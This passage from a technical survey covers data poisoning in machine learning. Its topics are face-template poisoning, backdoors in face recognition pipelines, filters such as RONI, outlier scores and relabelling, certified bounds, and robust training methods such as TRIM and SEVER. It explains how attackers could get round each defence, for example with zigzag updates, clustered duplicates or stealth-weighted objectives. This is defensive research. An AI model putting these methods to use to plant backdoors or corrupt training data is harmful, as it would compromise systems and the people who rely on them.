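Russu tested the method on one attacker and one victim. The system processed some ordinary attempts by the user and by impostors before the attack began. Sanitisation detected the attack after four updates and restored an earlier centroid. Without sanitisation, the same attack gave the attacker access and locked the victim out.

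Russu concedes that an attacker can avoid detection by placing the fakes closer to the current centroid, but argues that this takes many more fakes. The check in effect limits the centroid's movement to $d_s/k$ per update. If $d_s$ is 0.05 in the example above, an attacker who places every fake at half the update radius moves the centroid by exactly 0.05 in four updates and passes the check. Moving the centroid by 0.5 then takes 40 fakes instead of 20.

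The same setting that would let a patient attacker through can also block a genuine change. If the user grows a beard and all new images lie 0.2 from the old centroid, well inside the update region, three updates move the centroid by 0.054. This exceeds the limit, so the system restores the clean-shaven template, and it will do so again every time the template starts to adapt. Lovisotto and colleagues object to sanitisation because beards, pose and age shift a face's features in a consistent direction, and because the earlier work did not measure how many legitimate updates the defence would undo.

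They also reject Kloft and Laskov's idea of suspending updates when false alarms rise. Their own attack barely raises the number of false rejections, and the check would need a separate set of the user's images, which an authentication system doesn't have.

### Checking the direction of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues' own defence ignores how far the template moves and looks at the direction of each new image from the user's centroid. It takes three steps:

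1. For each accepted image with features $x_i$, compute its direction from the centroid $x_c$, written $\Delta x_i = x_c - x_i$.
2. Compute the cosine of the angle between the directions of two consecutive images,

$$\cos\theta_{i+1} = \frac{\Delta x_i \cdot \Delta x_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta x_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta x_{i+1}\rVert}.$$

3. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, treat the pair as poisoning and remove both images from the template.

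With two features and the centroid at (0, 0), fakes at (0.9, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.996. Genuine images at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.3) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0.

Lovisotto and colleagues built more than 1.1 million legitimate updates from victims' photographs to find out how often natural variation looks like an attack. They grouped the photographs so that consecutive images shared a feature, such as a beard or a similar age. The table shows the equal error rate for each cause of variation. This is the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of legitimate pairs it flags equals the share of poisoned pairs it misses.

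| Cause of variation | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses, and especially sunglasses, were the hardest case. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that the networks had not learned to ignore sunglasses because they are rare in the training photographs. A real system would use one threshold for everything. On FaceNet, this overall threshold is stricter than the one that produced the 14.3% for glasses, so the detector must flag an even larger share of the glasses pairs.

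With the overall threshold, the defence detected over 99% of attacks at the second injection. By then the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs. The detection rate is better than one would expect from the equal error rate for single pairs, and Lovisotto and colleagues do not explain why.

A false alarm does the user little harm, since the system loses two images for its template and the user still gets in. But it mostly affects people whose appearance has just changed, who need the updates most. The true rate of false alarms may also be higher than the rate in the table, because the experiment shuffled the photographs within each group, while a phone often records several images within minutes, in the same light and from the same angle.

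### An attacker who knows the rule

The experiment tested the detector only against the original attack, whose fakes all lie in roughly the same direction. An attacker who knows the rule could vary the direction. If the threshold were a cosine of 0.5, or 60 degrees, fakes that alternated 30 degrees to either side of the attacker's direction would stay at the threshold, and each would still make 87% of the progress of a straight step. This is harder to do on a deep network because the attacker cannot place samples exactly.

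The attacker may evade the rule without trying. It compares only consecutive updates, and when a phone is in daily use, the owner's images will often arrive between two fakes. Comparing each update with several earlier ones would fix this but would probably cause more false alarms.

The two defences miss different attacks, so using both would help. A zigzag attack still moves the template quickly, which sanitisation can detect. A slow attack in a straight line can pass sanitisation, but the angular rule could still flag it because it doesn't depend on the length of each step. An attacker could evade both with a slow zigzag, but would need many more fakes and face more chances of rejection. Neither Russu nor Lovisotto and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts this way.

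### Backdoors in the face network itself

Template poisoning changes one user's stored data while the system is in use. An attacker can also poison the photographs developers use to train the network, which puts a backdoor in every system that uses the network. Monitoring templates for drift would not reveal this second attack, because the templates don't change.

In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested such backdoors in complete face recognition systems, which run several networks in sequence. A detector finds the face and marks the eyes and mouth, an antispoofer rejects photographs and replayed videos, and an extractor computes the feature vector. The study covered 20 combinations of networks and 15 attack scenarios, with at most one network backdoored at a time.

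The main attack needs an insider who enrols while wearing a trigger, such as a small printed patch. Anyone who wears the same trigger can later pass as the insider. Template poisoning does not need the victim to cooperate. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to build a trigger that would match ordinary users without an insider, but it succeeded in at most 15.2% of cases, even against an extractor on its own.

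To succeed, a face with a trigger has to pass every stage, so the study multiplies the pass rates. In one system with a backdoored extractor, a faint wave pattern across the face gave

$$0.942 \times 0.794 \times 0.953 \approx 0.713,$$

a success rate of 71.3%. A small patch passed the extractor even more often, but the antispoofer let only 20.5% of those faces through, and the overall rate was 19.8%. The extractor was not the best target. When the backdoor was in the detector, the wave pattern made it misplace the eyes and mouth. The system then misaligned the faces so badly that the clean extractor could no longer tell different people apart, and 93.4% of attempts succeeded.

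These rates may not carry over to working products. In the same system, the clean antispoofer rejected 96% of genuine faces without a trigger, so almost no honest users would have got in. A weaker attack also worked without poisoning, with a specially optimised mask succeeding in 23.6% of attempts when no network had a backdoor.

Unlike the template attacks, some of these backdoors were tested with a real camera. Le Roux and colleagues trained an extractor to respond to a beige sticky note and photographed ten people holding one. About 70% of attempts succeeded when both photographs were taken on the same day, but only about 20% when they were taken on different days.

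The extractor learned a patch trigger reliably when 0.05% of its training images carried it, but failed to learn it at 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues therefore recommend large training sets with a cap on the number of images per person. They also noticed that a network trained from scratch learns the poisoned identity unusually fast, so their defence removes the ten identities the network learns fastest, one every 500 batches. This eliminated the backdoor in all five extractors they tested, with accuracy similar to normal training. The defence may not work as well on the backdoored extractors in their main experiments, which they made by retraining clean ones.

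## Finding and removing poisoned examples

Sanitising a face template means undoing suspicious updates. For other learners, it usually means using a filter to delete or relabel suspicious examples before training. A filter can identify these examples by their effect on the model, their distance from other examples, or their neighbours' labels.

### Testing the effect of each example

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence alongside their 2008 attacks on SpamBayes. It became known as RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", and takes three steps for each candidate example:

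1. Train one model on a set of examples without the candidate, and another with the candidate added.
2. Measure the accuracy of both models on held-out examples whose labels are known.
3. Reject the candidate if it lowers accuracy by more than a chosen margin.

RONI works best when one example can change the model noticeably. In the one-dimensional example with two class means, adding a point at 10 to a class of ten raises the error rate from 16% to 19%. In a class of 1,000, the same point raises it by about three in a million, too little for any realistic held-out set to reveal. RONI therefore needs small training sets, but Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) warn in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that it can overfit when examples are few compared with features, and that retraining for every example is often too slow.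 RONI may also miss an attack on a single future email, because the attack need not affect accuracy on others.

### Distance from trusted examples

Paudice and colleagues proposed a cheaper filter that never retrains the classifier:

1. Take a small set of trusted examples and separate it by class.
2. Give each trusted example an outlier score, such as its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example of its class.
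3. Set a threshold for each class, for instance at the 99th percentile of these scores.
4. Score every new example against the trusted examples of the class it claims to belong to, and delete it if the score exceeds the threshold.

They tested five ways of scoring examples against a slightly modified version of the gradient attack on LASSO. The Spambase classifier trained on 200 emails, and the MNIST classifier, which separated 1s from 7s, trained on 800 images. The attackers rounded the features of their finished emails to 0 or 1 to make them valid inputs. The table shows average test error over ten splits for four of the scores, with thresholds at the 99th percentile. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an example with the density around its neighbours.

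| Outlier score | Spambase, clean | Spambase, 20% poisoning | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 20% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Distance to fifth-nearest trusted example | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Distance to nearest of 20 random trusted examples | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 11.4% | 13.7% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

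The filters removed nearly all the damage on Spambase and most of it on MNIST, where the error still almost doubled. The attack was easy to detect because its objective does not keep poisoned points near real data. In a linear model, a mislabelled point's loss grows as it moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the gradient tends to push it out to the edge of the feasible set, as Frederickson and colleagues also found.

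Random label flips were harder to detect because each one is a copy of a real example with its label changed. With 20% poisoning on Spambase, they raised the error to 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. With the filter, random flips did more damage than the optimised attack. The ranking of attacks on an undefended learner can therefore change when a filter is added.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

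*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes a defence against wrong labels. For each training example, the defence finds the $k$ nearest other examples and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least $\eta$, the example takes that label. For example, suppose an email is labelled legitimate, but eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled spam. The defence relabels the email as spam if $\eta$ is 0.7, but keeps the original label if $\eta$ is 0.9.

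The test of the defence used a stronger attack than random flips. The attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retraining each time, keeps the most damaging flip, then searches for the next. Flipping 20 of 100 labels this way takes 1,810 retrainings. The attack multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on MNIST (1s against 7s) and 4.5 on Spambase. With relabelling, the error was close to its clean level on the breast cancer data and Spambase, and very slightly higher on MNIST.

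These experiments used $\eta = 0.5$. With two classes, at least half of an example's neighbours always have the same label, so every example takes the majority label of its neighbours. Relabelling slightly raised the error when there was no attack. Paudice and colleagues expect the classifier to tolerate wrongly changed labels because they should affect both classes about equally.

The attack chose its flips one by one, without trying to hide them. An attacker who can add points could defeat the defence by placing them close together. If $k$ is 10 and the attacker adds eleven copies of one mislabelled email, each copy's ten nearest neighbours are the other copies, which all have the same wrong label.

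### A bound on the damage after filtering

Testing a filter against known attacks does not show how much damage a better attack could do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given number of points that pass a given filter. They combined a sphere filter, which removes points too far from the mean of their class, with a slab filter, which measures that distance only along the line joining the two class means. The main analysis assumes that the filter knows the true means, so an attacker cannot shift the filter.

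The argument replaces the test loss, which is hard to bound, with something easier:

1. The test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training data. This requires enough data and suitable regularisation.
2. Adding the loss on the poisoned points can only increase the total, because a loss is never negative.
3. The filter removes no clean examples that matter much, so the calculation can treat the learner as training on all of them.

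The learner chooses the weights that minimise the total loss, so the result cannot be worse than with any other weights $w$. For any $w$, the loss after the worst attack is therefore at most

$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i, f_w(x_i)\big) + \varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell\big(y, f_w(x)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples, $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of points that pass the filter. The second term contains only one location because, for fixed weights, the worst attack puts every poisoned point where the loss is highest.

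The algorithm searches for the weights that minimise $U(w)$. At each step, it finds the point in $\mathcal{F}$ that the current model fits worst, records $U(w)$, and updates the weights using the gradient of $U$. The lowest recorded value is the upper bound. The points it finds form an attack, and training on them gives a lower bound. For a convex loss and a fixed filter, the gap between the two bounds provably shrinks as the dataset grows.

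A one-feature example shows how the bound depends on the filter. Half the clean examples are at 1 with label +1 and half are at −1 with label −1. The model is $f(x) = wx$, trained with the hinge loss, and the attacker adds 3% poisoned points. If the filter accepts points within 1.5 of their class mean, the worst point labelled +1 is at −0.5. The lowest value of $U$ is 0.045, at $w = 1$, where the model classifies every clean example correctly, so all the loss comes from the poisoned points. If the filter accepts points within 50, the worst point labelled +1 is at −49 and the lowest value of $U$ is 1.03. An attacker who puts all the poisoned points there moves the best weight to about −0.02, so the model misclassifies every clean example.

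With 30% poisoning, Steinhardt and colleagues certified error rates of at most 7% for MNIST (1s against 7s) and 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. The attack that their algorithm produced nearly reached the bound on the training loss, which showed that this bound was tight.

For text, the gap between the upper bound and the attack was large. An email's features are word counts, which must be whole numbers. The upper bound ignored this restriction, while the attack had to obey it and could only approximate the best whole-number solution. The attack still raised the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoning. Most of the reviews' 89,527 word features are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. These irrelevant features enlarge the set of points that pass the filter without moving the class means further apart.

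The guarantee also weakens when the filter estimates the class means from poisoned data. With 30% poisoning, the attacker could shift a class mean, which rotated the slab and let in points the original filter would have rejected. The error reached 40% on MNIST and 22% on the dog and fish photographs. With up to 5% poisoning, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets as resilient. Computing the bound requires clean data, so the bound helps a developer choose a filter on known datasets but cannot certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

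### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks to get past five common filters at once. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and all five learned what was normal from the poisoned dataset. Besides the sphere and slab filters, they tested these three:

- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples it fits worst.
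- The singular-value filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and removes examples that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

A few poisoned points can influence these three filters, so the attack places its points close together. If six copies share one location, each has its fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero. Concentrating the points need not weaken the attack, because Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, two distinct points (one per class) can produce any model that a larger variety of points could. The proof assumes that the filter is fixed and that the region it accepts for each class is convex. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can make the copies differ by adding a little random noise.

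Poisoning only 3% of the data barely moves the class means, so concentrating the poisoned points does not get them past the sphere and slab filters. The attacker instead treats the filters' limits as constraints and projects each point back into the accepted region after every step. For text, word counts must also be rounded to whole numbers, which can push an email outside the sphere. A count of 0.5, for example, becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, which raises its average square from 0.25 to 0.5. The attack therefore limits the expected squared distance after rounding.

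Koh and colleagues solved the resulting problem with three attacks. The influence attack follows the attack gradient, which is computed from the optimality conditions. The KKT attack uses gradient cancelling to push the model towards a chosen set of bad weights, a method that Lu and colleagues later used on neural networks. The KKT attack reached 17% error on the Enron spam data in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes. The min-max attack extends the algorithm behind the 2017 bound.

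The next table shows the test error with 3% poisoning for the most effective attack tried on each dataset. Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it significantly raised the error under every filter.

| Data | Before the attack | After the attack and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST, 1s against 7s | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

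The ranking of the datasets agrees with the 2017 analysis. A basic gradient attack that used projection, but not concentration or the better treatment of rounding, did not raise the Enron error above 10%. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters contributed almost nothing, since the attacks would not have been more effective without them. The sphere filter was essential, because without it a poisoned point could lie arbitrarily far away.

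The attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the learner's settings, which a real spammer would not know. Their emails only had to be valid lists of word counts, so a human reader might have recognised them as nonsense.

### Poisoned points in the middle of a class

Beta poisoning, the density-based attack on linear classifiers, places mislabelled points where another class is densest. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that these points lie unusually close to one another and to the mean of the wrong class. They designed four filters around this pattern:

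- The proximity filter flags an example if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is *below* a threshold. By default, the neighbours are the nearest tenth of the dataset.
- The mean-distance filter flags an example if it lies within a set distance of the other class's mean.
- The clustering filter sorts the same distances into clusters and flags the cluster closest to that mean.
- The neighbourhood filter finds the majority label among an example's nearest neighbours, then among twice as many, and flags the example if the two labels differ.

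The tests used 4s and 6s from MNIST, aeroplanes and ships from CIFAR-10, and the more varied images of CIFAR-100, with a poisoning rate of 20%. Each cell below gives precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned), then recall (the share of poisoned images the filter flagged).

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 97% |
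| Mean distance | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% |
| Clustering | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% | 100%, 98% |
| Neighbourhood | 55%, 100% | 62%, 98% | 39%, 95% |

These scores are a best case, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned cannot do that. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the proximity filter needed a threshold between about 3 and 5. Lower values missed poisoned images, and higher ones flagged genuine images.

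The high poisoning rate also helped. At 20%, the tenth of the dataset nearest to a poisoned image can all be poisoned too. At 5%, at least half of those neighbours would be genuine, which would raise the average distance unless the defender used fewer neighbours. An attacker could also spread the poisoned points out, but Gulciftci and Gursoy left attacks designed to evade their filters for future work. Their proximity rule flags points in crowded regions, which ordinary outlier detection treats as safe.

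### Making detectability part of the attacker's objective

The constraints of 2018 describe particular filters. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published an attack on regression models that does not assume the attacker knows which defence is in use. The attacker maximises

$$\alpha\,L(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{val}}, w) - (1-\alpha)\,R,$$

where $L$ is the validation error, $R$ is the risk of detection, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. At $\alpha = 1$, the attacker cares only about damage.

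To calculate $R$, the attacker shifts the regression line fitted to clean data up and down by $\sigma$, the typical size of its errors. The risk is the product of the poisoned points' losses under the two shifted lines. For a single point at a vertical distance of $e$ standard deviations from the clean line, the risk is proportional to $(e^2-1)^2$, which is 1 on the line, 0 at one standard deviation, 9 at two and 64 at three. The penalty therefore favours points far enough away to pull the line but still look like ordinary noise. The attacker divides each part of the objective by a reference value so that the larger part doesn't dominate.

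The experiments covered loan interest rates (3,361 training examples), heart disease (1,599), Boston house prices (253) and household energy use (9,868). Poisoned points replaced up to 45% of each training set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested several defences, including TRIM, which trains on the examples with the smallest errors, and SEVER, which looks for examples with unusual gradients. They measured each defence's gain, the percentage by which it reduced the test error compared with no defence. A rise in error from 0.20 without a defence to 0.25 with one is a gain of −25%.

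At $\alpha = 0.1$, the stealthiest setting, most defences had a negative gain, so the learner would have done better without them. Even at $\alpha = 1$, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. Stealthier attacks were also weaker, so a negative gain does not mean that the error was higher than under an aggressive attack. On neural networks with two hidden layers, most defences failed in the same way.

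The settings may explain part of the failure. Because the defender does not know how many points are poisoned, the experiments used defences that reject 40% of the training set. If only 5% is poisoned, the defence throws away genuine data making up at least 35% of the training set. But TRIM also failed in a small artificial example, even when given the number of poisoned points. Above about 24% poisoning, the fitted line had moved so far that genuine points could have larger errors than poisoned ones.

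Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose an alternative called BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation, and rejects points that lie too many standard deviations from the predicted value. Poisoning that adds scatter also increases the standard deviation, which widens the range of accepted values. The user doesn't have to guess the number of poisoned points. BayesClean did better than most other defences once more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned, including under stealthy attacks.

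The published rule compares the absolute value of the target with the absolute value of the upper edge of the band. Taken literally, it would reject a target of −3 when the model predicts exactly −3 with a standard deviation of 1. The intended rule presumably limits the distance between target and prediction. In the experiments, that limit was half a standard deviation. With normally distributed noise, this would discard about 62% of clean examples, though it need not tilt the fitted line if it removes examples equally from both sides.

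### Rare examples and trusted data

A filter that removes a fixed share of the data does so even when there is no attack. In the Enron experiment, the attacker added about 124 emails to 4,137 genuine ones. A filter that deletes 5% of each class removes about 213 emails, and if it catches none of the attacker's emails, all of those it removes are genuine.

The losses fall mainly on unusual examples. Suppose 1% of legitimate emails are in a language that no other emails use. A distance filter could delete all of them, and the trained model might then misclassify half of such emails instead of 5%. The error on legitimate mail would rise by only 0.45 percentage points, so the problem would be hard to see in average accuracy. Relabelling can do similar harm. If four genuine emails form a group surrounded by spam and $k$ is 10, each has three genuine neighbours and seven spam neighbours, so all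 four are relabelled as spam. An attacker could exploit such mistakes. Koh and colleagues mention, but do not test, an attack that makes the filter discard especially useful clean examples.

Trusted data can give a filter a reference that the attacker has not influenced, but they are expensive to obtain. The outlier tests of 2018 used as many trusted examples as training examples, with 200 of each for Spambase and 800 of each for MNIST. The relabelling tests used 100 of each and used the trusted ones to choose $k$. A defender with that much reliable labelled data could train on it alone and avoid the poisoned examples. Filtering makes more sense when the untrusted dataset is much larger than the trusted one.

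In the regression study, a defence called DUTI used trusted sets about 3% as large as the training sets. It generally performed well but did poorly on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples. A small trusted set is also likely to miss the rare groups that most need protection from the filter. Trusted sets go out of date too. Developers retrain because the data change, and a filter based on old trusted examples may reject the new material the model needs to learn.

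## Training methods that limit the influence of poisoned examples

Some defences train the model in a way that stops a small group of examples from changing it much. Unlike filters, they do not have to identify the poisoned examples, which is hard when an attack is stealthy. The simplest such defence is regularisation, which most learning algorithms already use.

### What a stronger penalty buys

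The least-squares learner from the earlier example fits a line $y = wx$ to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the attacker adds a point $(x, -2)$. With a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, the fitted slope becomes

$$w = \frac{5-2x}{5+x^2+\lambda}.$$

The table shows the loss on the validation point (1, 1) when the attacker finds the best $x$ for each value of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Loss without attack | Loss after the best attack | Increase |
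|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.665 | 0.540 |
| 40 | 0.395 | 0.609 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty cuts the increase in loss caused by the attack by more than two thirds, but mainly because the clean model is already poor. The loss after the attack falls only from 0.685 to 0.609, so judging robustness by the increase alone overrates heavily regularised models.

A learner that can choose $\lambda$ after the data arrive does better than any row of the table. Without an attack, it chooses $\lambda = 0$, which gives zero loss on the trusted point (1, 1). With the poisoned point at 5.85, increasing $\lambda$ always lowers the loss, towards 0.5, because it raises the slope from −0.17 towards zero.

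### Re-tuning the penalty under attack

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, put this choice into the bilevel problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{\mathcal{D}_c}\; L(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, \hat w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat w \in \arg\min_{w}\, \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}\cup\mathcal{D}_c,\, w,\, \lambda).$$

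The defender holds a small trusted validation set, and the attacker knows it. Each round updates the poisoned points by gradient ascent on the validation loss and $\lambda$ by gradient descent on the same loss. One backward pass through truncated training computes both gradients.

A test at a fixed $\lambda$, like those of 2015, overstates the damage to a developer who re-tunes $\lambda$. Costa and colleagues also assumed a fixed penalty when they calculated upper limits on damage for logistic regression, so those limits apply only if the penalty stays the same.

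In a small demonstration with 32 training points, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues placed one poisoned point at many positions and found the best penalty strength, $\lambda$, for each. The best $\lambda$ was largest where the poisoned point could do the most harm. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* found that the learned $\lambda$ eventually levelled off as poisoning increased, so the penalty can compensate for only a limited amount of poisoning.

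Neural networks gained more from re-tuning than logistic regression did, probably because a flexible model gives the attacker more ways to change the decision boundary. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an early version of this work, trained a network with 266,433 parameters on 512 examples to tell dogs from fish. With a weak fixed penalty, poisoning 16.6% of the training set raised the error to 12%. With learned penalties, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the training set was poisoned.

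The learned penalties grew fastest in the later layers, which suggests that the attack had most of its effect there. However, the error was about the same whether each layer had its own penalty or the whole network shared one.

In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, a larger trusted set did not always help the defender. Smaller sets gave lower errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while larger ones gave lower errors on CIFAR-10. The attacker uses the same set to tune the poisoned points, and those points do more harm to new inputs when the set has more examples.

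These results do not guarantee robustness, because the attack may have stopped at a local optimum. The method also relies on the validation loss to reveal the attack. An integrity attack on one chosen input hardly changes that loss, so the method would not raise $\lambda$ in response. The experiments covered only attacks on overall accuracy.

### TRIM: fitting the points that fit best

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. In regression the target value is a number, so the attacker can move it along the gradient together with the features. The strongest attack in the study raised the mean squared error to as much as 155.7 times its clean value. In a LASSO model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, 20% poisoning changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients.

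Their defence, TRIM, assumes that $p$ of the $N$ training examples are poisoned and that the other $n = N - p$ are clean:

1. Choose $n$ examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every example, which is the gap between its true and predicted values.
3. Keep the $n$ examples with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

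The loss never rises from one round to the next, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure always ends. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. Let $\alpha = p/n$ be the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, $w^\star$ the model trained on clean data alone, and $\hat w$ the model with the lowest possible trimmed loss. Then there is a set $\mathcal{D}'$ of at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean examples for which

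$$\mathrm{MSE}(\mathcal{D}', \hat w) \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}, w^\star).$$

The proof begins with the clean data, which are one possible choice of $n$ examples, so the best trimmed loss cannot exceed the clean model's loss. At most $p$ of the examples that TRIM keeps are poisoned, so at least $n - p = (1-\alpha)n$ are clean. Their total squared error cannot exceed that of the whole kept set, and dividing by the number of clean examples gives the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$. If there is one poisoned example for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25.

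The bound needs no assumption about how the data are distributed, but it has three limitations. The defender must know $p$. The bound covers only most of the clean examples, so the model may fit the rest very badly. It also applies only to the best trimmed fit, and the algorithm may stop at a worse one.

The least-squares example shows how that can happen. With the poisoned point at $x = 5.85$, the line fitted to all three points has a slope of −0.17. The residuals are 1.17 and 2.34 for the clean points but only 1.00 for the poisoned one, because that point pulled the line towards itself. If TRIM keeps the two points with the smallest residuals, it discards the clean point (2, 2). The refitted slope is −0.30, which is worse than with no defence, and further rounds don't change it. Of the three pairs TRIM could start from, only the clean pair leads to the correct slope of 1. A third of the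 data is poisoned in this example, far more than in most attacks.

TRIM worked very well against the attacks of 2018 at realistic poisoning rates. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on data about warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with poisoning rates of up to 20%. For ridge regression and LASSO, its error was within 1% of the clean model's error or lower. On the house price data, TRIM took 0.02 seconds, while RONI took 15.69 seconds.

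Older methods did much worse. On the house price data, regression with the Huber loss had 3.28 times the error of undefended ridge regression. Robust feature selection with the trimmed inner product did worst, multiplying the error by up to 63,087, because real features are correlated and its theory assumes independence between them.

These tests gave TRIM the true number of poisoned points. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, varied the assumed share of poisoned points between 0% and 10%. Test error rose when the estimate was too low, because poisoned points stayed in the training set, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean data.

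A later defence, Proda, depends less on a lucky choice of starting examples. It fits models to many small random groups, keeps the examples that each model fits best, refits, and chooses the result with the lowest error. With 20% poisoning, about 11% of groups of ten contain no poisoned points, so some models start from clean data. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested stealthy attacks in 2026, Proda still performed much like TRIM, well at low poisoning rates and poorly at high ones. Even with some clean starting groups, Proda can choose a wrong model if the poisoned points fit it better than the clean points fit the right one.

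### SEVER: looking at gradients

In the example that defeats TRIM, the poisoned point has the smallest residual but the largest gradient. The gradient of an example's loss with respect to the slope is its residual (predicted minus true value) times its $x$. At the slope of −0.17, the gradients are −1.17 and −4.68 for the clean points and +5.85 for the poisoned one. They sum to zero, as they must at the optimum, so the poisoned point's gradient is as large as the two clean gradients combined.

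Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built a defence on this imbalance. It works with many kinds of learner:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute the loss gradient of each example at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component along that direction.
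5. If the scores add up to more than a set limit, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, and remove every example that reaches it.
6. Retrain, and stop when step 5 removes nothing.

The scores in the example are 1.37, 21.9 and 34.3. If the total exceeds the limit, step 5 always removes the poisoned point. It also removes (2, 2) in 64% of cases, but either clean point alone gives the correct slope. SEVER removes all three points only in the 4% of cases where the threshold falls below 1.37.

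The poisoned gradients stand out less as their number grows. Suppose 95 clean examples have an average gradient of 0.5 in some direction under a poisoned model. Five poisoned examples must then average −9.5 to cancel them. With 70 clean and 30 poisoned examples, the poisoned ones need to average only about −1.2, which may be well within the normal spread.

The guarantee has two main conditions. At every setting of the weights, the clean gradients must have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their average must be close to the true gradient for the whole population. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is corrupt, SEVER then returns, with probability at least 9/10, weights at which the true loss has a slope of at most the order of

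$$\gamma + \sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\gamma$ is the imprecision of the ordinary learner. For a convex loss, this also limits how far the result can be from the best possible loss. For a neural network, a small slope may belong to a bad model.

The bound does not grow with the number of features, which is the main advance over older robust statistics, but the number of examples needed to meet the conditions grows with the number of parameters. The bound also leaves out a constant factor, so a developer cannot calculate a maximum error from it.

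Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on Enron emails, using attacks designed to get past outlier filters. With 1% poisoning, the test error was 7.4% with SEVER and 13.4% to 20.5% with other defences, compared with 3% without an attack. On a drug-design task with 10% poisoning, the mean squared error was 1.42 with SEVER and 1.51 to 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on clean data. SEVER removed much of the damage, but the spam filter still made more than twice as many mistakes as one trained on clean data.

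### Voting among models trained on separate data

The guarantees for TRIM and SEVER concern the model's loss. A certificate for a single prediction needs a different construction, which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021):

1. Use a hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, to assign each training example to one of $k$ groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
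3. Let the $k$ models vote on each new input.

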